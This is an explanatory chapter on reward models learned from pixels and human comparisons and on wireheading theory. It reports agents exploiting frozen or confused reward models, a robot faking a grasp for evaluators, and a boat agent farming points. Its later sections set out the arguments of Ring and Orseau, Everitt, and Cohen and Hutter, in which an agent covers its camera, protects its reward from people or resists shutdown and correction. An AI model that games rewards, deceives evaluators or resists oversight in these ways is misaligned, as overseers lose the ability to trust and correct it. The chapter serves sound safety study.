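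The agent then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, with the score covered. After every 100,000 steps, comparisons of recent clips were added and the reward model was updated. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program judged which clip was better by checking which had earned more engine reward, and in some runs human contractors judged instead. Some of the runs judged by a program also included automatic comparisons that always preferred a clip of the expert to a clip of the agent from when it had trained only by imitation.

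According to the paper's results section, combining demonstrations and preferences beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, but according to the abstract, it did so in seven of nine. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the trained agents.

The table compares the expert's average score with those of two agents that learned from the demonstrations. One agent trained on the learned reward, with program labels and automatic labels, and the other trained on the engine reward.

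| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Engine reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

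The learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye and worse elsewhere, although its labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. Proportionally, the gap is largest in Seaquest. When a game ended, the agent received a small penalty but no signal that the game was over, and it gained more by shooting enemies until its air ran out than by surfacing. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the model had trouble learning how much more rescuing a full load of divers is worth than a hit.

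Ibarz and colleagues checked the predicted reward by plotting it against the engine reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With program labels, the two rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over the 1,000-step stretches. With human labels, they disagreed in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Part of the disagreement came from what the contractors wanted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, even though dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

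### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

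The paper traces such exploits to timing. A model can predict about the right total reward for a long stretch of play but assign it to the wrong moments. Suppose taking a key is worth 1, but the model gives 0.2 for each of the last five steps of the approach. A player who takes the key gets 1 in total, as intended. A player who repeatedly takes four of those steps and turns back gets 0.8 each time, and can do this forever without taking the key. Recordings of players who always took the key wouldn't reveal the error.

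Christiano and colleagues saw a milder case in Pong, where an agent trained without fresh labels rallied endlessly. The frozen reward models are stronger evidence because each had already been used to train a successful agent.

### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model can also rely on the wrong part of the picture. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on frames of expert Atari play labelled with the engine reward, then blurred one region of the frame at a time to see how much the output changed. The output depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display, which Christiano and colleagues had masked, in Seaquest.

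Seaquest shows the new score in the same frame as the reward, so the model only had to detect that some pixels had changed. Breakout shows it one step later, too late to help predict that reward. Covering the score made the predictions for Seaquest much noisier but did not change those for Breakout.

Noisier predictions harmed the policy surprisingly little. In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward scored 712 with the score visible and 540 with it covered. Agents trained on the engine reward dropped further, from 1,746 to 934, even though covering the score did not change their reward. The learned-reward agents therefore scored 41% as much as the engine-reward agents with the score visible and 58% as much with it covered.

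Michaud and colleagues studied a reward model trained on a small grid world where the agent earns 1 for stepping onto a goal square. The model had learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible, because an agent standing on the goal hides it. This rule is right for every frame in the training data. When the researchers deleted the goal from a frame, the model still returned nearly 1. Policies trained on this reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the world with two goals. They would fail in a world containing an object that erases the goals, because reaching that object would earn the full predicted reward.

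Causal confusion means learning from something that accompanies success without causing it. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using reward models that received lists of measurements instead of images. They labelled 52,326 pairs of recordings using the true reward and tested each reward model on pairs it had not seen.

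| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm had optimized the learned reward. In all three tasks, the poor policy had a higher total under the reward model than the policy trained on the true reward, with 45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task.

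The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A good reward includes −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where |d| and d are equal, so the model could fit them with −d. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 while −d is +10, so the robot got the most reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

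In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy. A designer can do this when the input is a list of named measurements, but not when it is an image. Masking the score on the screen removes only one of the many features that correlate with reward.

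Higher test accuracy didn't reliably lead to a better policy either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

### A grasp seen from one side

Sometimes the reward model learns the human judgments correctly, but the judgments are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared videos of its attempts, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

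A flat picture shows little about depth, so a hand near the object and a hand around it can look the same. More comparisons of such videos would only have reinforced the error. OpenAI solved this problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge the distance. The simulator held the positions of the hand and the object, so a program with access to them could have detected the false grasps directly.

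### Recent measurements with images

Vision-language models now make similar errors when they judge robots. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for reasoning about robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes another kind of error, in which rewording the instruction changes the reward for the same recording.

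Training can reinforce behavior that a learned reward wrongly scores as success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model. The model often signaled success too early. Predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

A rising success rate can hide bad behaviour that a policy learns from its reward model. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot policy on the image-based reward model Robometer raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and in training on a physical robot, even though the reward models scored successes above failures. The paper's explanation is that training favours any outcome that scores higher than the outcomes it can replace,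 so wrong-object failures can become more common by replacing failures that score even lower.

As an invented example, suppose each training round multiplies every outcome's share by its score, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | 0.9 | 30% | 69% |
| Wrong object | 0.6 | 10% | 15% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 60% | 15% |

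Successes more than double, and wrong-object failures also increase by half. In this simple model, the share of these failures would fall in the next round because the average score has risen above 0.6. A real policy may not get that far, or its successes and wrong-object failures may not compete directly.

The rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so a designer can apply it before training. *CriticHack* also proposes a repair that requires no labels. A program redraws the frames so that every object not named in the instruction is back in its original place, and the reward model scores the attempt again. If the robot moved the wrong object, the redrawn frames don't show it. The repair stopped wrong-object failures from increasing on both simulated tasks and on the physical robot.

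Raising the threshold for success is simpler. *VLAW* (2026) found that a yes-or-no reward model too often classed failed robot attempts as successes, so it accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts, but a policy can still be rewarded for failed attempts that score above 0.8.

A model can also earn a high reward for a correct answer while citing visual evidence it made up. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that did this on a question about a chart. A reward based only on the final answer can't detect the made-up evidence.

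Researchers disagree about how readily training makes false positives more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes conflicting results from language models trained with automatic checkers, some suggesting that training tolerates a good deal of checker error and others that it amplifies even rare exploits. In the paper's own experiments, exploitation increased when the same error applied to more prompts, but not when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The experiments didn't include images, but the same pattern would make sense for a judge of game frames, since the policy can generalise more from an error in every room with a key than from an error tied to one rare frame.

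### Correct readings of a poor measure

An agent can reach a high reward by unwanted means even when the reward is read without error. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on the company's Universe platform. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and finishing the race isn't rewarded directly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher than human players on average.

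The readings here were correct, because the boat did earn the points. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the real goal. Shaping can't cause this problem if the extra reward for moving from situation s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ could be the fraction of the course completed. Without discounting (γ = 1), a boat that circles back to where it started gains and loses the same amount, so the lap adds no reward, whereas targets that reappear give it points on every lap.

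Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a more extreme case in Q*bert. They trained networks with an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and averages the best ones to get the next network. One network completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The network couldn't trigger this bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score.

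Another network jumped off the pyramid when an enemy came close, which made the enemy follow it over the edge. The kill earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the network had lost, and the network then repeated the trick. The Q*bert agent of Brown and colleagues discovered a similar trick, but here the engine reward led to it.

### Fresh labels

The most direct way to fix a faulty reward model is to label the current policy's behavior. If an agent starts walking back and forth in front of a key, clips of this soon appear among the comparisons and lose to clips in which the player takes the key. Training on these comparisons lowers the reward the model predicts for walking back and forth.

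Ibarz and colleagues provide the best Atari evidence on training a policy against a learned reward. When they updated the reward model throughout training, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. But human labels arrived only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so a policy had plenty of time to exploit an error before anyone corrected it.

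Fresh labels didn't help in every case. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten new recordings from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and retrained the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low, but the policy was still poor. They call this a preliminary test, and it differs from the Atari experiments in too many ways to identify the cause. Fresh labels also can't correct the false grasp unless the people labeling get a better view.

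### Penalising disagreement

A designer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, from different starting weights or on different samples of the labels. They should agree on familiar frames and often differ on strange ones. The agent then receives

r = mean(r̂) − k · sd(r̂),

where sd is the standard deviation of the predictions and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 1, three predictions of 4 give a reward of 4. Predictions of 8, 2 and 2 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.8, so the reward falls to 1.2.

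Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and by Eisenstein as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimization. There is less evidence from Atari. Ibarz and colleagues found that using disagreement to choose which clips to label worked no better than choosing at random. They did not use an ensemble for the reward itself, so they did not test the penalty.

The penalty works only if the models make different mistakes. Three models trained on the same feeding recordings could all learn −d instead of −|d| and give the same wrong reward to the spoon behind the head. The strong vision-language judges that Sun and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

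### Stopping early

If the true score rises and then falls, a designer can stop training near the peak, but can't locate it from the predicted reward, which keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but this assumes a starting policy worth staying close to, such as a language model or an Atari agent that has imitated an expert. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random has to move a long way from its first policy before it can play at all.

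Another way to limit the distance is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy leaves familiar situations. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the recordings from the policy's own behaviour, and used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two. They varied the penalty's strength over a thousandfold range, but the policy did even worse at every strength, apparently because it could also exploit the second network's errors.

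### Checking against the engine

In Atari, a designer can run the current policy for a few games at regular intervals and record the engine score without using it for training. If the predicted reward rises while the engine score falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues detected the failures of their frozen reward models with this comparison. Designers can also use it to decide when to stop training, and it takes almost no extra compute in an emulator.

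A researcher who saves 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best engine score has selected the policy partly by the engine reward, and so can't claim to have trained it from the screen alone. Reporting the last version, or choosing the stopping point in advance, avoids this problem.

Without the game engine, people can inspect a sample of the agent's play. It helps to include the clips with the highest predicted rewards, since a random sample may miss a rare exploit that earns a high predicted reward. It also helps to count each kind of failure separately, because the overall success rate in *CriticHack* improved even as wrong-object failures increased.

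None of these comparisons would have revealed the circling boat or the blinking platforms, because the score on the screen matched the score in memory. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the Q*bert bug by watching the agent play.

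## What a reward computed from perception refers to

An agent in training receives a number as its reward, and its designer hopes it will learn to pursue what the number stands for, such as shooting targets. When the reward comes from a camera, there are several steps between shooting a target and receiving the reward. In the shooting game from the first chapter, the player hits a target worth 30 points, and the game adds 30 to the score in memory. The digits on the display change from 285 to 315, the camera takes a picture of them, and the score reader turns the picture into a reward of 30.

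In an emulator these steps nearly always agree. An agent that had learned to value hits would play just like one that had learned to value high printed scores, so the designer can't tell from ordinary training which one they have produced. With a camera, someone can change one step without changing the earlier ones.

| What happens | Target hit | Score in memory | Digits on display | Camera picture | Reward |
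|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player hits the target | yes | 315 | 315 | 315 | +30 |
| Somebody edits the memory | no | 315 | 315 | 315 | +30 |
| Somebody draws new digits on the display | no | 285 | 315 | 315 | +30 |
| Somebody holds a card in front of the camera | no | 285 | 285 | 315 | +30 |
| Somebody edits the agent's program | no | 285 | 285 | 285 | +30 |

The reward is the same in every row. If the agent caused the change, training would strengthen that behaviour, whether shooting the target or holding up the card.

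What a trained policy pursues can still differ from what training increases, because it depends on which features the network learned to respond to. The Physical Atari robot gets its whole reward from the reward tags, but the software crops them out of the picture before the policy receives it. The policy can't respond to the tags, so it must have learned to respond to the game. Further training could teach it to cover the tags with false ones instead if it had some way to do so, but its motors only move a joystick.

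### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They split the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes on its way to the agent:

oₜ = d(aₜ, oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is what the inner environment sends, oₜ is what the agent receives, and d is a program the agent chooses as part of its action aₜ. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The card in front of the camera is a crude delusion box because it changes what the agent receives.

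The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. The reinforcement learning version receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1 forever.

Ring and Orseau also work out how sure of the box the agent has to be. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that in a world without a box the agent would get the maximum reward. The first exceeds the second when

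P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For an agent that expects 0.6 per step, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. This is an upper limit, and the agent may start using the box much earlier.

Changing the goal doesn't necessarily help. A goal-seeking agent, which gets utility when its observations match a description, programs the box to produce those observations. The Atari agent of Aytar and colleagues was rewarded for reaching the same situations as a YouTube video, and it would also get that reward if a tablet played the video in front of its camera. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly would make the box produce something easy to predict. Only the fourth type, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing new about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself.

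The reinforcement learning agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. This information matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also change the agent's code. An agent with a permanent reward of 1 can't gain any more reward, and it can lose reward only if it is altered. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive.

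They present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The basic concern is older than their paper. According to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the thought experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Researchers often call this wireheading, after experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

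### Corrupted reward channels

An agent's reward can go wrong without the agent intending anything. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that finds it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. They treat this as the same problem as deliberate wireheading and the circling boat from the last chapter.

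Their model adds a corruption function C to the usual Markov decision process. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

C may leave the reward unchanged in the kitchen, but it turns every reward into 1 in the shower. Unlike the random errors that Wang and colleagues corrected, this error doesn't average out, because the robot gets the same false reward each time it returns to the shower.

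Without some assumption about C, the robot can't learn what to do. Suppose it can spend each of 100 steps either standing in the shower or baking cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 for both. Two worlds fit that experience:

| | True reward for showering | True reward for baking | Observed reward for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: the shower corrupts the reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World B: the kitchen corrupts the reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |

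If the robot bakes for k steps, it earns k in world A and 100 − k in world B. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100. The shortfall, called regret, is 100 − k in world A and k in world B. The larger of the two is at least 50, so even the best policy can only halve the worst possible regret of 100.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. For each world, there is another where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption exactly offsets the difference, so the agent observes the same things in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

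A designer can rule out some of these worlds. For example, the robot might have a set of safe states, such as the laboratory, where engineers have made sure that the reward is right, and at most q corrupt states elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues show that even with these limits, an agent that reasons about the corruption using Bayesian probability can still have nearly the maximum regret, even if it can also reach every state, stay in any state and find plenty of high rewards.

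Data from elsewhere may help where more data about the same state from the same sensor won't. In decoupled reinforcement learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a supervisor in the laboratory might tell the robot that showering is worthless, and the shower can't corrupt that message. If at most q of the sources can be wrong, the majority of 2q + 1 reports about a state gives its true reward, so three reports are enough when one source is bad.

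However, the sources have to fail independently. Three score readers that share a camera would all accept the same card. A reader on a second camera might not, and a person who checked the final score on the television would not. For the same reason, checking a learned reward against the emulator's memory works well in Atari, where changes to the picture cannot alter the memory.

The paper's other remedy, quantilisation, has the agent pick at random among states with high observed reward instead of picking the highest. Suppose 200 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and one of them is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that picks the highest goes to the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random among the 200 ends up there only 0.5% of the time and earns a true reward of at least 0.895 on average. This works only when good states greatly outnumber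 corrupt ones.

### Changing the reader or changing its input

In later work, published in 2021, Everitt and co-authors focused on tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, rather than on cases like the circling boat, where it exploits a badly chosen reward. An agent could rewrite the score reader so that it always returns 999,999. It could instead put a card in front of the camera, which they call tampering with the reward function's inputs. If people train the reward model, the agent could also influence their feedback.

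They analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. For a score read by camera, a chain of arrows runs from the game through the memory, the display and the picture to the reward. The joystick has an arrow only to the game. If the agent also controls an arm, a second arrow runs from its action directly to the picture, so the agent can raise the reward without affecting the game. A designer can look for such paths before training.

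The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. If an agent that plans ahead judges every possible future by its current reward function, it gains nothing by rewriting the score reader, because the current reader would still return 285 from the screen. This rule doesn't stop the agent from using the card, because the current reader returns 315 when given a picture of a card with 315 on it.

To rule out the card, the reward has to depend on the agent's estimate of the state of the world, not directly on its latest observation. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes this as the natural way to avoid wireheading. An agent that has just put up a card correctly estimates that the game still holds 285 points, so it gets no credit for the other 30. Hibbard has compared this with his concern for his dogs, which continues when they are out of sight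 and wouldn't be satisfied by a false picture of them.

The method depends on an accurate model. Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That answer is weaker for an agent that learns only from a camera. Its model can be good enough to win at Breakout without distinguishing the score in memory from the score in the picture, because the two never differed in its experience.

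Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward itself. A reward for actually hitting a target is evidence that hits are valuable, but a reward that the agent has arranged for itself gives no information about value. The agent might still benefit from changing its own beliefs, so they constrain its actions to remove that incentive. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every act that would count as wireheading.

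### A number on a box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover the difference between the reward and what it was meant to measure, and would choose the reward. Cohen and Hutter's explanation of the argument, in an article republished by The Decoder, starts with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward.

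All the agent's past rewards matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's picture. To find out which will determine future rewards, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1, whatever the box displays, and conclude that the picture determines the reward.

Cohen counts six assumptions behind the full argument. In the plainer terms of the article, they are roughly these:

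1. The agent thinks of both explanations for its past rewards.
2. It plans rationally and understands the value of a test.
3. It has no strong built-in conviction that the box is what counts.
4. It can carry out the test without risking much reward.
5. An agent could in principle gain enough power to protect its reward from people.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

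The first four lead to the test. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little doubt is needed. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, the box accurately displays 0.6, and the agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that the box determines the reward. If it leaves the camera alone, it expects a total reward of 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 under either hypothesis.

Now suppose it covers the camera for one step. If the box determines the reward, assume that the trial costs it that step's 0.6. It then removes the paper and earns 999 × 0.6 = 599.4. If the picture determines the reward, it gets 1 straight away, leaves the paper in place and earns 1,000. The expected total is

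0.9 × 599.4 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 639.

The trial's expected reward is 39 higher than that of honest work, even though the agent thinks the trial will probably fail. If p is the probability that the picture determines the reward and n is the number of steps left, the trial has the higher expected reward whenever 0.4np > 0.6(1 − p). The minimum p that satisfies this falls quickly as the agent plans further ahead.

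| Steps left | Smallest p at which the test pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |

These thresholds are much lower than the 71% from Ring and Orseau's formula for the same average reward, mostly because this agent can take the paper down again if the test fails. The table also shows why Cohen and Hutter suggest banning agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

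With the last two assumptions, the argument concludes that the agent would cause a catastrophe. Once the agent knows that its reward depends on the picture, it tries to keep the camera showing a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to make that slightly more certain, for instance by protecting the camera from people who want to remove the paper. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as competition for resources, in which the agent would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

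### Replies, and what each one denies

The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, also published in 2022. Turner describes reward as something that changes the agent during training, not necessarily something the trained agent wants. DQN, for example, uses the reward only to update its network, so it doesn't need the reward once training stops. The network continues to hit the ball in Breakout because training strengthened that behaviour.

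People who defend this view against Cohen accept the first assumption, that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from. They deny that it would therefore pursue that reward, which Cohen's second assumption takes for granted if "rational" means choosing whatever brings the most reward. One of them compares the agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug.

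Cohen replies that the step follows from competence. An agent that does well in many unfamiliar video games has to find out what counts as success in each one. If it does so by observing what brings reward and then pursues that, it is in practice seeking reward, whatever its deeper reason. A critic answers that a person who likes winning games doesn't want points from cheating. Such a player learns from the score display which actions the game rewards, but gets no satisfaction from a card with a higher number on it. The critic seems right that an agent could succeed at ordinary games whether it seeks reward or wants to win, since the card never appears in them.

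Turner's objection may apply to some algorithms more than others. SafeDreamer's planner does pursue reward explicitly, because it chooses actions by the reward its network predicts. But that network was trained where the events and the picture always agreed, so its prediction for a covered camera could follow either one. The agent won't consider both hypotheses and plan a test to separate them, so the first assumption is the doubtful one for this kind of agent.

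Agents that don't want reward may still try to control it. Quintin Pope, who largely agrees with Turner, has noted that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. He calls this seeking power rather than reward, but if the AI succeeded, people would lose control of the button either way.

Hibbard's proposal and Everitt and Hutter's both reject the third assumption by trying to build agents that treat reward as being about the world rather than the picture. Somebody would still have to make this design work, and it answers Cohen's argument only for agents built that way.

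The fourth assumption fails if people are watching. If they would switch the agent off for good as soon as it touched the camera, then under either hypothesis, running the test would forfeit nearly all of the 600 the agent expects, and no level of doubt would make the test worthwhile. This supervision protects against an agent that expects detection but does little against one that can cover the camera unnoticed.

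Many people who reject the conclusion probably doubt the fifth or sixth assumption, that a machine could win a contest with humanity. Others say the six assumptions don't imply a catastrophe without further premises. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assigns a probability to each assumption and to various ways of preventing such agents, and argues for a risk above 35%. This estimate rests on personal judgments, and a reader who gives one of the assumptions a low probability will get a very different number.

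### LeCun's agent computes its own cost

So far the reward has come from outside the agent. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes an agent that computes a cost internally, from its own perception. The paper is a plan for future research and reports no experiments.

In this design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how the state would change under different actions. An actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a state s has two parts:

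C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The designer fixes the intrinsic cost IC, and the agent can't change it by learning, because LeCun wants to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. He compares this cost to pain and hunger. In a robot, it could rise when the battery is low or a joint is under too much force. He also suggests drives for curiosity and human company, with praise treated as pleasant and human pain as unpleasant. Another module, the configurator, can adjust how much each drive counts.

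The trainable critic TC predicts the intrinsic cost that will follow later. The agent stores past states with the costs that came after them, and trains the critic to reduce the error

‖IC(sₜ₊δ) − TC(sₜ)‖²,

where δ is the delay. Suppose a Seaquest agent has an intrinsic cost of 1 when it loses a life and 0 otherwise. If a submarine with almost no air was lost δ steps later in half of the stored cases, the error is smallest when the critic gives that situation a cost of 0.5. The critic lets the agent avoid running out of air without having to predict every step up to the death.

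The cost in LeCun's agent is mathematically an ordinary reward with the sign reversed. But unlike SafeDreamer, the agent has no simulator to report the true cost, so nothing outside the agent corrects the cost if its perception is wrong.

### Byrnes's criticism

In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, published a detailed criticism of LeCun's paper. Part of his argument is that a simple drive such as a cost for low energy gives an agent a reason to stop people from turning off its power, and that curiosity gives it a reason to resist being confined to a dull task. LeCun expects the social drives to balance these, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work.

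Byrnes guesses that people would watch video from the robot's camera and label each moment for signs of human joy, pain or praise. A network would learn to predict these labels, and the designer would then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes expects failures in both the frozen network, which may give absurd values to situations unlike its training data, and the critic, which may misjudge a plan unlike any the agent has tried.

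Both errors are worse in an agent than in a passive classifier, because the agent searches for low costs. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making its own, and discovers that certain strange textures lower it much further. The textures exploit a flaw in a part of the AI that it can't change. Byrnes adds that the example stops being harmless once somebody wants to stop the film.

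This is the same problem as the card in front of the camera, except that there is no score to check the reward against. Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues provide some evidence that the worry is realistic. Agents in those experiments exploited frozen reward models, which a frozen social drive would resemble. The remedy there was to update the reward model with fresh labels, but LeCun's rule against changing the intrinsic cost forbids this, at least while the agent is running.

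One of the first people to reply to Byrnes said he had the inputs wrong. Byrnes had described a network that scores video frames, but according to this person, the cost module receives variables computed by the perception module and the world model, and those variables already represent people and objects in some form. Byrnes said he had wondered about this and hadn't been sure.

The way the agent plans supports the reply. To compare two plans, the actor needs the cost of states that haven't happened yet. LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract features of those states instead of their pixels, so a cost module that accepted only camera pictures would have nothing to evaluate. Some drives could still use a direct sensor reading, such as the battery level, if the world model predicted that reading too.

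Learned variables don't remove the problem, and they add one that pixels don't have. The world model continues to learn, so the meaning of its variables may change while the cost module stays fixed. Suppose the perception module represents a lost life as (1, 0) and a cleared level as (0, 1), and the fixed cost is the first number. Further training might swap the two representations. The world model can adapt and predict as well as before, but the cost module now assigns a cost to clearing a level and none to losing a life. DreamerV3 avoids this by training its reward output along with the rest of the model, but that requires a continuing supply of true rewards.

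Byrnes also asked how anyone would label such variables. A person can look at a frame and mark it as showing pain. But if the input represents how the AI interprets a scene, and the scene includes both someone's physical comfort and their distress, the labeller has to know which of the two the input currently represents.

Other participants suggested ways around these difficulties. A designer could let the world model's higher levels change only very slowly, and revise the cost module between versions of the system. Separate networks could translate the model's states into text that people can read. It is also common practice to fit a small classifier to the internal features of a trained video model, using a modest number of labels. Byrnes accepted this last point but said the hard part is deciding what the classifier should detect and keeping its output correct when a capable agent is looking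 for exceptions.

LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets and cars, which engineers achieved by continual refinement rather than by solving the whole problem in advance. Byrnes thinks engineers can't leave the cost function for later refinement in a system meant to be as capable as people, because an agent with the wrong drives might resist correction. They therefore disagree more about whether people could still fix the cost function after seeing it fail than about how it would work.

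### What experiments could show

Most of these arguments concern agents that nobody has built. Everitt and colleagues illustrate theirs with simple experiments, and other researchers have simulated wireheading in small grid worlds. In such experiments, the designer provides the shortcut, and an agent that explores will eventually try it. The results show that learning strengthens tampering once it has happened, but not that an agent would think of testing the shortcut beforehand, as Cohen and Hutter claim an advanced one would.

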